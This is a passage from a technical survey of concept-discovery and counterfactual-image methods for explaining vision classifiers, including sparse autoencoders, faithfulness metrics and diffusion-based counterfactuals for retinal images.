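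People struggled with MCD's concepts. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) asked 41 participants to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts. Participants were right 31% of the time with MCD, 43% with ACE, and 70% with HU-MCD, the researchers' own successor to MCD. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

HU-MCD keeps the subspaces but returns to segmenting images. It uses the Segment Anything Model, which traces the outlines of objects and their parts well. It then passes a mask through the network so that most layers ignore everything outside the segment, instead of filling that area with grey. The resulting concepts can help an investigator look for spurious signals. Those for "tailed frog", for example, included human hands, presumably because people had held the frogs for the photographs.

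The new segmentation also limits what HU-MCD can find. It ignores segments that cover less than 1% of the image. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a common input size, this excludes anything smaller than about 22 by 22 pixels, so a small tag in the corner of an X-ray could be discarded before the search for concepts begins. The method would probably also miss a slight change in grain across the whole X-ray, because it has no outline to trace.

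### Longer lists of features

Sparse autoencoders extract thousands of features at once. Researchers first used them mainly on language models, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes their more recent use to recover object parts, textures and attributes from vision models. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns, and sparse autoencoders offer a way around this problem.

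A sparse autoencoder has two parts. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, write them as

$$z = \sigma(W^{\top}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns an activation $x$ into a longer list $z$ that gives the strength of each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets many of these strengths to zero, for example all the negative ones. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $D$, by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. The two $b$ terms are learned constants. Training minimises

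$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $R(z)$ is a penalty for using many features, such as the sum of their strengths. A larger $\lambda$ makes features more expensive. Some versions instead allow a fixed number of active features, and most add a term that keeps features from falling out of use.

The activation for the paw in the snow, $(2, 3, 2)$, shows why sparsity helps. Three features that each control one of the numbers could rebuild it perfectly, but the snow and fur features could do the same with only two. Limiting the autoencoder to two active features per activation therefore encourages it to learn snow and fur.

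The list can be much longer than the activation because most features are inactive for any one image. Benou and Riklin Raviv used 2,048 features for whole images, of which 64 could be active at once, and 8,192 for patches, of which 12 could be active. Collars and fur can therefore each have their own feature. All classes share the list, so the investigator can also check whether the collar feature is active for both huskies and wolves.

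The investigator still has to choose the layer, the length of the feature list, the strictness of the penalty and the training images. If few training images contain collars, the autoencoder gains little from learning them. If only 12 features can be active in a patch, the thirteenth strongest doesn't appear, even if the classifier uses it. Some features in a long list may also go unused. In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained six existing designs with 16,384 features each, and between 38% and 71% of the features were ever active on new images. They also warn that a concept may be split across several features, mixed with others or missing altogether.

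### Linking features to classes during training

An investigator studying the wolf class wants to inspect only the features that matter for wolves, not all 16,384. Investigators usually train the autoencoder first and then search for those features. ClasSAE instead learns the features and the classes they go with at the same time.

Each feature has a limited budget for claiming classes. With the setting the researchers used, a feature claims 40 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on average, but specialised features can claim fewer and general ones more. For an image of class $c$ with $k$ active features, ClasSAE calculates

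$$s_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i M_{ic},$$

where $p_i$ is close to 1 if feature $i$ is active and $M_{ic}$ is close to 1 if that feature has claimed the class. If eight features are active for a wolf and six of them have claimed "wolf", the score is 0.75. Training raises this score for the correct class while keeping the reconstruction error low. It can do so by changing the claims or by changing which features are active, so the class labels shape the features themselves.

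The claims agreed with the associations measured on new images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82. The similarity was only 0.41 for a comparable autoencoder whose features the researchers matched to classes after training. Using the claims alone, the researchers could identify an image's class 75% of the time, and every feature was active for at least one new image. However, the reconstruction captured less of the variation in the activations, 93.4% instead of 97.3%. Shuffling the class labels restored the reconstruction but eliminated the agreement with new images, so the labels were responsible for both the better agreement and the poorer reconstruction.

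ClasSAE was also better at removing a class without disturbing others when the edit covered enough features. On a standard test of such edits, it scored 0.51 with 600 features per class, compared with 0.05 for the comparable autoencoder. With only 20 features per class, ClasSAE scored 0.08 and the other autoencoder scored 0.45. ClasSAE seems to spread each class over more features, so an investigator may have to look at more of them to understand the class.

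A claim also does not show that a classifier relies on the feature. Stępień and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of the training, a feature claims a class if it is active sufficiently more often for that class than for images in general. A snow feature would therefore claim "wolf" if wolves often stand in snow, whether or not a classifier relies on the snow. The experiments used CLIP's image embeddings and the true ImageNet labels, so there was no separate classifier whose mistakes the claims could explain. The claims are best used as a shortlist of features to examine.

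### Giving the features names

With a handful of concepts, a person can look at the images or segments that contain most of each one and decide what they share. Even a good method leaves some concepts that people cannot name. In the study by Grobrügge and colleagues, participants found 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 50% for MCD and 46% for ACE. People cannot inspect the longest lists by hand, which *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) puts at more than 100,000 features. The paper describes the most common alternative, which is to collect the samples that activate a feature and have a language model identify what they share.

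Another way to name a feature is to choose the best match from a list of words. Benou and Riklin Raviv point out that a feature that responds to licence plates may be named "car" if words are matched to whole images, because the plates are always on cars. They match words to individual patches instead. This should correct the name when the feature occupies its own part of the image, but not when it is a property of the whole object, such as its colour.

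Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, present PCBM-ReD, a pipeline that names concepts as it turns an existing image encoder into a bottleneck model. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and collect the images that activate each feature most strongly. A multimodal language model describes what helps to identify each image's category, and a language model summarises the descriptions as candidate concepts. The language model then scores the candidates, and the researchers discard those with low scores. An algorithm repeatedly picks, from the remaining candidates, the phrase that most improves the reconstruction of the image embeddings from text embeddings. The final model represents each image as a weighted sum of a few phrases and predicts the class from that sum.

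PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy across 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings, so the named concepts kept nearly all the information needed for these tasks. But the final model uses the text embeddings of the phrases, not the features they are meant to describe. If the language model describes a feature wrongly, the wrong phrase enters the model and the feature may be lost.

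The scoring step causes a more serious problem for anyone looking for faults. Gong and colleagues tell the language model to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help to tell the classes apart and avoid shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. This makes sense for building a trustworthy classifier, but the pipeline would have thrown away a feature for the snow behind the wolves even if the autoencoder had found it and the language model had named it correctly. An investigator who borrows this naming method should leave out the filter and read the low-scoring concepts first.

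## Checking extracted concepts

An extraction method returns concepts even when there is nothing meaningful to find. K-means, for example, would sort even random numbers into 25 groups. Before relying on extracted concepts, an investigator can check whether they account for the classifier's scores, whether a second run finds them again, and whether they correspond to anything people have a name for. The same set of concepts can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

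### Rebuilding the scores from the concepts

Many extraction papers test faithfulness by deleting the most important concepts and measuring how far the classifier's performance falls. ACE paints the relevant segments grey, MCD fills them with invented background, and CRAFT sets the amount of a concept to zero in the activations. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that nobody knows whether these edits remove the whole concept and leave other concepts unchanged. An image with grey patches is also unlike the images the classifier was trained on, so the classifier's score may fall for reasons unrelated to the concept.

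Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), tries to rebuild the classifier's scores from the explanation. An explanation gives the amount of each concept in the image and the importance of each concept for a class. SURF multiplies the two and adds up the results:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $i$ and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. Kumar and Ahuja keep the formula this simple because it stands for the calculation a reader would have to do mentally. If only a complicated formula can recover the scores, the reader still doesn't know how the concepts lead to the answer.

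SURF then compares the rebuilt scores with the real ones for every class, both as logits and as probabilities. The error in the probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged over the images. Suppose the classifier gives wolf 0.7, husky 0.2 and fox 0.1, while the concepts give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The error is 0.2, so a fifth of the probability is on the wrong class. A test based only on the top class would show perfect agreement, since wolf is first in both.

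To test the measure itself, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations of a network that classifies photographs of objects. The first uses the weights of the network's last layer as its concepts and importances, so it is perfect by definition. The second keeps these concepts but gives them random importances, and the third uses random concepts and random importances. A good measure should give the first an error of zero and the other two larger errors. The table shows the error in the probabilities according to SURF and two earlier measures, one from ICE and one from ConceptSHAP, another extraction method.

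| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the activation from the concepts and passes it through the last layer. It doesn't use the importances, so its score is the same even when they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activation, and it gave the random concepts a much higher score than the perfect ones.

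SURF's score of zero in the first row is guaranteed because its formula differs from the last layer's only by a constant. In the second row, even with random importances, the rebuilt scores put the same class first as the classifier did for 97.5% of the images, so agreement on the top class is very weak evidence of faithfulness.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven extraction methods on the same network, with five concepts per class.

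| Method | Same top class | Error in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |

The seventh method, CDISCO, had an error of 0.932. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. In a separate test on a network that estimates people's ages, estimates based on the sparse autoencoder's concepts differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. The network's own average error was 5.14 years.

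The errors are large partly because most of these methods extract each class's concepts only from images of that class. To rebuild the husky score for a photograph of a wolf, SURF has to use concepts extracted from husky images. This matters less to an investigator who only wants to know what raised the wolf score. MCD also loses accuracy because SURF leaves out MCD's remainder, which nobody can interpret.

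The result for CRAFT also depends on what its importances mean. For the paw in the snow in the previous section, the amounts of snow and fur were both 1 and the Sobol indices were 0.84 and 0.16. SURF's formula multiplies each amount by its index and adds the products, which gives 1.0, but the wolf logit was 3.6. Sobol indices are shares of variation, so there is no reason to expect the products to add up to the logit. CRAFT's poor score shows that a reader cannot calculate the class scores from its explanations, but it doesn't show that CRAFT found the wrong concepts.

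Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of extracted concepts grew. Both eventually levelled off, and that is a sensible point for an investigator to stop adding concepts. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although it had done better in a deletion test. SURF works only at the last layer, so it cannot check concepts that CRAFT or ACE extract from earlier layers.

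### What accurate reconstruction guarantees

Kůr and colleagues provide a guarantee that also covers earlier layers. It applies to any method that can rebuild an activation from its concepts, including ICE, CRAFT, MCD and sparse autoencoders. They proved that

$$\text{output error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error},$$

where both errors are root-mean-square averages over a set of images, and $L$ is the most that the later layers can magnify a change in the activations. If the concepts rebuild every activation perfectly, they therefore contain everything the classifier needs to produce its output.

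In the snow example, the wolf logit was a weighted sum of three activations with weights 1, 0.2 and 0.5, which makes $L$ about 1.14. If a reconstruction gets only the second activation wrong, by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.1, but the guarantee allows an error of 0.57 because it covers the worst case. Kůr and colleagues found a similar gap in a network trained on ImageNet, where the real output error was about a quarter of the limit at the last layer and about a tenth one stage earlier.

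They also checked whether the contributions of the individual concepts add up to the logit. If both the reconstruction and the later layers are linear, the contributions add up exactly to the logit of the reconstructed activation. For an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder, the guaranteed limit on the error was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so the limit is of little practical use.

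The guarantee covers average error, which can be low even when the concepts miss a rare feature such as a collar. It also applies only to the kind of images used to measure the error. Concepts that reconstruct images of wolves accurately may do badly on huskies, so ICE can reproduce the wolf logit well and still do poorly on SURF.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the concepts mean anything, as Kůr and colleagues acknowledge. The snow direction $(2, 0, 1)$ and the fur direction $(0, 3, 1)$ rebuild all four crops in the example exactly. Their sum, $(2, 3, 2)$, and their difference, $(2, -3, 0)$, do too if the amounts can be negative. The snowbank is one unit of each, and the wolf's back is half a unit of the sum minus half a unit of the difference. This second pair reproduces the wolf logit just as well, but no one could give either direction a sensible name. An algorithm that only minimises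 the reconstruction error might return either pair, and a different one on the next run.

### Comparing separate runs

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings can learn quite different features if they start from different random values, even though limiting the number of active features should steer both towards the snow and fur directions. An investigator who finds a collar feature in one run would want to know whether it appears in another.

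Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspect that the encoder contributes to these differences. It estimates the strengths of all the features in a single step, and its errors then affect how the autoencoder learns the directions. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), replaces the encoder with a separate calculation for each activation $x$. It looks for strengths $a_j$, none of them negative, that minimise

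$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Da - b\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j,$$

where $D$, $b$ and $\lambda$ have the same roles as in a sparse autoencoder. The penalty makes the strengths too small. For a single feature with a true strength of 2 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the best value is 1.5. ConSDL therefore keeps the selected features but recalculates their strengths without the penalty, which restores the 2. It then updates the directions and repeats the process. An extra term discourages features that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

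Choi and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations made by adding up known directions. With 3,072 directions, all equally common, a standard type of sparse autoencoder recovered them almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the similarity fell to 0.18. ConSDL recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. This supports using repeatability to judge a method when the true features are unknown, though real activations may not be simple sums of separate directions.

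The next tests used two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models. The researchers paired up the features from two runs and measured how similar their directions were and how closely their strengths agreed, meaning how strongly each feature responds to a given input. ConSDL averaged 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for strengths, 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six sparse autoencoder designs. It beat the best design on each measure by only 1.9% and 13.3%, so its main gain is in how closely the strengths agree.

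A high repeatability score can also be misleading. Without the term that discourages similar directions, ConSDL scored 0.85 for directions on CLIP, compared with 0.78 for the full method. But 5,564 of the 12,288 features in the version without this term were duplicates, and duplicates within a run make it easier to find a match in another run.

Choi and colleagues also measured how well one feature, or a combination of five, could identify an image's class. The scores are averages over six datasets, and a perfect score is 1.

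| Method | CLIP, one feature | CLIP, five features | DINOv2, one feature | DINOv2, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Best sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

They describe the losses as marginal, but with five features on DINOv2, ConSDL did worse than five of the six sparse autoencoders. This may be because its features are narrower, so five of them cover less of a class. Where one autoencoder had a single feature for beer bottles, ConSDL had five similar ones, which responded to details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Narrow features could still be more useful to an investigator, because "bubbles" is a more specific clue than "beer", but there are more of them to inspect. ConSDL also takes longer to train.

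A feature that appears in every run may still have no effect on a classifier's answer. CLIP and DINOv2 are general image models, so these experiments measured how stable the features are, not whether a particular classifier uses them.

### Matching features to labels

If people have already labelled the concepts in a set of images, an investigator can check whether any extracted feature is active in the images with a given label. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* does this for 312 attributes of birds and 80 kinds of everyday object, using sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2. It measures the match with the F1 score, which is high only if the feature is active in most of the images with the label and in few others.

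A concept may be spread over several features, so the evaluation also covers combinations of up to three. In a made-up example, ten images show snow. One feature is active only in five of these, all sunlit, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Another is active in four images of shaded snow and one of a white wall, which gives 0.53. If an image is counted as snow when either feature is active, the pair identifies nine of the ten snow images with one false positive, and the score rises to 0.9. In the real tests, combinations consistently matched the labels better than single features.

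A long list of features will contain some good matches by chance. The researchers therefore take an untrained autoencoder with a list of the same length and subtract its score from the trained autoencoder's score. This comparison also exposed a weakness in an existing measure, which checks whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other, because the measure gave trained and untrained autoencoders similar scores.

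A feature can also match a label because it responds to something that usually appears alongside the concept. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast. They made another 2,534 pairs by removing one kind of object from a photograph. If a combination of features represents umbrellas, it should stop activating when the umbrella is removed.

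For one common autoencoder design trained on CLIP's activations for birds, the match with the labels improved as the list grew to 2,048 features, but the response to the edited images peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. The longer lists seem to have contained more features that only occurred alongside the labelled attributes. The researchers recommend lists of moderate length, although the decline was milder with DINOv2. The longest list tested had 4,096 features, and the autoencoders learned from fairly small collections of images, so the advice may not apply to autoencoders with longer lists trained on ImageNet.

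### What labels add

Linear classifiers trained with the labels on the same activations matched those labels much better than any of the sparse autoencoders did. The activations therefore contained information about the concepts that the autoencoders had not isolated in a few features. An investigator who already has labels for snow will probably get a better snow detector by training a CAV than by searching a list of extracted features.

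How the investigator reads a labelled direction also matters. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, which compute a separate activation for each small patch of an image. In one dataset, at most about 40% of the patches that showed a concept clearly stood out from patches in images without it, but most images with the concept had at least one patch that did. Goldberg and colleagues therefore judge an image by its highest-scoring patch. They compared this rule with averaging over all patches and with asking the model, a version of Llama that accepts images, whether the concept was present. The table gives the F1 scores.

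| Dataset | Asking the model | Labelled direction, average patch | Labelled direction, highest patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Pascal | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

With averaging, the labelled directions did about as well as a question in plain English, but with the highest patch they did 8 to 14 points better, so the labels helped only when combined with a good way of reading the activations. Every direction in the table came from labels, so these scores don't compare labels with sparse autoencoders. For sparse-autoencoder features, Goldberg and colleagues say only that detection with the highest patch "remains competitive". The rule also needs labelled images to set its threshold, even if the features came from an unlabelled search.

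These results suggest one reason for the low matches in the evaluation with bird and object labels. That evaluation used a single activation for the whole image, in which a small detail such as the colour of a bird's eye could easily be lost. But the linear classifiers did better with the same activations, so this cannot explain the whole gap.

### Features that match no label

A low match may mean the extraction has failed. In the evaluation, the best feature for "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, including one with no visible ball. For birds with purple underparts, even the best combination of features picked out the wrong images. Such birds are rare in the dataset, so the autoencoder probably had too few examples to learn the attribute. It could miss a rare spurious signal for the same reason.

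But the labels may also be wrong, or may group things differently from the model. The features that best matched "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, including some that were orange only underneath. "Orange bird" is a recognisable concept, but it was not on the list. Another combination of features correctly picked out a bird with a striped breast that someone had labelled wrongly. The researchers suggest that some unmatched features may represent backgrounds or simple visual properties that matter to the model. For example, a classifier that relies on the grain in images from a particular X-ray machine might have a feature for it, which would not match anything on a list of diseases and body parts.

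The match alone cannot distinguish these cases, and discarding every unmatched feature would remove the discoveries that justify an exploratory search. An investigator can look at the images that activate the feature, check whether it reappears in a second run, and measure its effect on the wolf logit. An unmatched feature that reappears and strongly affects the logit deserves attention even if nobody can name it yet. If a feature has no effect on the logit, it does not explain the "wolf" prediction, even if it matches "snow" perfectly.

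## Generating images that show what changes the prediction

The images that most strongly activate an extracted concept often have several things in common, so the person naming the concept has to guess which of them matters. A generative model can reduce the guesswork by changing something in a photograph, so that the investigator can compare the two versions and the classifier's score for each. A counterfactual image is an edited version that shows what change would alter the classifier's output. If removing the snow behind an animal changes the label from "wolf" to "husky", and nothing else looks different, the investigator has reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the snow.

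Anyone with a photo editor could try this for snow. To find features that nobody has listed, the generative model has to generate the edits itself, and the edits have to change the classifier's prediction.

### Training a generator to suit the classifier

*Explaining in Style* introduces StylEx, which adapts a generative adversarial network (GAN) called StyleGAN2. A GAN has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. In StyleGAN2, a long list of numbers called style coordinates controls the generator, and one coordinate often controls one visual property, such as pupil size. These coordinates are the attributes that StylEx searches.

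StylEx trains an encoder along with the generator and the discriminator, while the classifier stays fixed. The encoder turns a training image $x$ into a list of numbers. StylEx appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to this list, converts the result into style coordinates, and has the generator draw a reconstruction $x'$. The encoder makes it possible to edit real photographs, and giving the generator the classifier's output encourages it to learn attributes that affect that output. Training minimises the sum of four terms:

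$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}.$$

The adversarial term $L_{\text{adv}}$ favours images that the discriminator classifies as real. The regularisation term $L_{\text{reg}}$ comes from StyleGAN2 and keeps equal-sized steps in the generator's input from changing the image by very different amounts. The reconstruction term $L_{\text{rec}}$ compares $x'$ with $x$ using their pixels, a learned measure of visual similarity, and their encoder outputs.

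The classifier term $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the KL divergence between $C(x')$ and $C(x)$, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It is needed because a small retinal lesion covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly affects the other terms. Suppose the classifier gives the original a 90% probability of disease. If the reconstruction lacks the lesion and gets 10%, the classifier term is 1.76. If the reconstruction includes the lesion and gets 85%, the term is 0.01. Minimizing this term therefore trains the generator to include the lesion.

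### Searching for the attributes that matter

The trained generator has thousands of style coordinates, most of which have little effect on the classifier. AttFind searches for those with a larger effect. It starts with images that the classifier does not assign to a target class, changes each coordinate in both directions, and records how much the target logit rises. It then selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise, sets aside every image whose logit rose by more than a threshold, and repeats the search on the remaining images.

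In an invented example, the images are three photographs of huskies, the target class is "wolf" and the threshold is 1. The table shows how much each of three attributes raises the wolf logit.

| Attribute | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.20 |

AttFind first selects A, which explains images 1 and 2, and sets those images aside. Only image 3 is left, so it selects B next. A person looking at the edits might then see that A adds snow and B removes a collar. Ranking attributes by their average effect would have put C second, although C affects the same two images as A and may only be another way of whitening the ground. Setting aside explained images helps AttFind find attributes that matter for only a few images.

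AttFind ignores a coordinate if increasing and decreasing it both raise the target logit on average, because the direction of its effect is inconsistent. The search also requires many edits. *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of StyleGAN with 9,088 style coordinates. Testing each in both directions on 100 images would take about 1.8 million generated images.

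The selected attributes can also explain a single decision. One method lists the attributes that individually have the largest effects on the prediction for that image. The other adds attribute changes one at a time until the prediction flips, which is useful when no single change is enough. For one leaf that a classifier had labeled sick, changing three attributes had small effects separately but together changed the prediction to "healthy".

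### What StylEx achieved

To test the attributes, the researchers changed up to ten of them in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the prediction flipped. They compared StylEx to AttFind applied to an ordinary StyleGAN2, and to an earlier method that selects the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes.

| Classifier | Earlier method | AttFind, ordinary generator | StylEx |
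|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

For faces, the search accounts for nearly all the improvement. Training with the classifier matters most for leaves, wild cats and retinas. Without this training, the classifier classified all the generated retinas as healthy, so there was no sign of disease to add or remove. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes rarely flipped the prediction. With 40 attributes, 94% of the predictions flipped, but few people could take in an explanation with that many parts.

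Changing an attribute can flip a prediction without people being able to tell what changed. In a user study, participants watched animations of two attributes and had to recognise one of them in a new image. With StylEx, they were right 93.3% of the time for cats and dogs, compared with 65% for the earlier method. For leaves, the figures were almost the same, at 91.6% and 91%, even though the earlier method's attributes rarely flipped a prediction. People can therefore easily recognise some attributes that have little effect on the classifier's prediction.

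Other participants described the attributes in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier, and for all but one of the StylEx attributes, every description had a word in common. These tests covered familiar subjects but not retinas, where the flip rate was highest and where naming an attribute may require an ophthalmologist. However, the researchers report that the top retinal attributes matched known signs of the disease.

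### What the generator can hide

The classifier term requires the reconstruction to get the same score as the original, but the scores can match for different reasons. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on both a hospital tag and a shadow on the lung. A generator that cannot draw the tag could darken the shadow until the score matches the original's. The classifier term would then be close to zero, but no attribute would control the tag. An investigator should therefore compare some originals with their reconstructions before looking at any attributes. If the tag is missing from the reconstructions, its absence from the attributes is not evidence that the classifier ignores it.

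An attribute can also change several things at once. When Li and colleagues used StyleGAN to change the outline of a face, the mouth opened and the skin changed colour. If the classifier's score rises after such an edit, the rise may be due entirely to the mouth or the skin colour.

They deal with this by using a program that locates facial landmarks to work out how each control affects each part of the face. In a simplified example, one control widens the outline by 1 and opens the mouth by 1, while another only opens the mouth by 1. Turning the first up by 1 and the second down by 1 widens the outline without changing the mouth. As they held more of the face constant, a step of the same size changed the outline less. The method also requires a landmark program for the subject, and someone has to decide which parts should stay the same. It gives the investigator more control but makes the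 search less open-ended.

Generated edits can also be unrealistic. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) lists visual artefacts, missing objects and inherited biases among the weaknesses of generative explanations. An artefact can affect the classifier's score by itself. If removing a collar leaves a blurred patch on the dog's neck, the classifier may be responding to the blur rather than to the missing collar. Baia and Cavallaro avoid generating an image by subtracting a phrase's embedding from the image's embedding, but then nobody can see what the edit did.

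StylEx also has practical limits. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) points out that it needs a new GAN for every classifier, requires people to label each attribute by hand, and works on images of a single subject, such as a face or a leaf, but not on whole scenes. Most research has since moved to diffusion models, which can generate a much wider range of images.

### How a diffusion model makes a counterfactual image

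A diffusion model is a network trained to reverse each step of a process that adds random noise to images in many small steps until only noise is left. It can then turn pure noise into a new image. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to use diffusion to generate counterfactual images, using the classifier's gradients to steer the noise removal.

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko et al., 2025) applies this approach to retinal images. The method adds noise to a patient's image for half of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps, which preserves the image's overall structure, and then gradually removes the noise. At each removal step, the diffusion model moves the image towards something realistic, the classifier's gradient moves it towards the target class, and a penalty pulls it back towards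 the original. This takes just over a minute per image on one graphics card.

The classifier's gradient is hard to use because the image is still noisy during most of the process. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) objects that many methods therefore depend on a separate classifier that works on noisy images. Some methods instead estimate the finished image and give that to the classifier, but *FiRe* warns that errors in the estimate can make the gradients unstable.

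The second difficulty is that a change too small for people to see can alter an ordinary classifier's answer. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used only their ordinary classifier's gradients to add disease to images of healthy retinas, the lesions were hardly noticeable. They therefore trained a second classifier to resist such tiny changes. Its gradients produced clear lesions, but its balanced accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier. Their final method uses the second classifier's gradient, adjusted to stay within a certain angle of the ordinary classifier's gradient.

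This makes the images more useful to doctors but less useful for investigating the first classifier, because the images also depend on another model. The faint lesions may have been closer to the change that would alter the first classifier's prediction. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) does without the second classifier. It uses a heatmap-style explanation to choose the region to edit and discards the parts of the original classifier's gradient outside that region.

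### Showing the images to eye specialists

Ilanchezian and colleagues showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers two real photographs of the retina and one of their counterfactual images, and gave them up to 20 seconds to pick out the generated one. Participants were right 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The ophthalmologists found the generated image about 90% of the time when it came from an older method that edits pixels without a diffusion model.

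In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether images showed diabetic retinopathy that would need a referral. They were right about 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals, so the edits seem to have added and removed signs that doctors recognise. However, the test used only 20 images of each kind, and the true accuracy on the counterfactuals could plausibly be as low as about 64%. The researchers had also chosen counterfactuals that most participants in the first test had taken for real.

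The method did less well on cross-sectional scans of the retina. Ophthalmologists picked out the generated scan more often than chance for every class, and 67% of the time when it was meant to look normal. The diffusion model's small local changes were convincing, but its results were worse when the overall shape also had to change. When it removed a disease, it filled the cavities with suitable texture but didn't restore the thickness of the retina.

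It also left out some signs of disease. For the most advanced stages of retinopathy, it usually drew a few scattered haemorrhages but no laser scars or heavy bleeding. The researchers think this is mainly because the training data contained few such cases, though it is also possible that the classifier did not use these signs. An investigator could not tell from the images which explanation was right.

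How much an edit changes the image also depends on how strongly the method penalizes departures from the original. With a strong penalty, 27% of the edits meant to make a diseased retina look healthy failed to change the classifier's answer, compared with only 6% with a weak one. With the weakest penalty tested, the lesions disappeared completely, but so did parts of the original blood vessel pattern. An investigator who saw only those images might conclude that the classifier relies on the vessels.

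These tests measured whether the images look real and make medical sense, which is what matters for teaching students or patients. An investigator looking for faults needs images that faithfully show what the classifier relies on. If it relied on a device logo, a faithful counterfactual would change the logo, and the result would make no medical sense. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest using their method to look for such shortcuts, but they did not test this.

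### Isolating one attribute

A basic diffusion counterfactual changes whatever moves the classifier towards the target class, so it doesn't isolate single attributes as StylEx tries to do. One edit may add both haemorrhages and pale deposits to an image of a retina. The investigator then learns that the combination changes the prediction, but not which part was necessary.

*MaskDiME* (2026) narrows the edit by restricting it to parts of the image. It uses the classifier's gradients to choose which regions may change, and updates those regions as the edit proceeds. This would keep the background intact while an ear changes, but the ear's colour and shape could still change together. Restricting the edit to regions also cannot isolate a property of the whole image, such as its grain.

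*DifCluE* (2025) instead looks for several ways to reach the same class. It trains a diffusion model with an encoder, clusters the encoded images of a class, and makes one counterfactual for each cluster. A wolf classifier might yield one edit towards wolves in snow and another towards wolves in forests. Each would be more specific than an edit towards wolves in general, but wolves in the same cluster may share more than their background.

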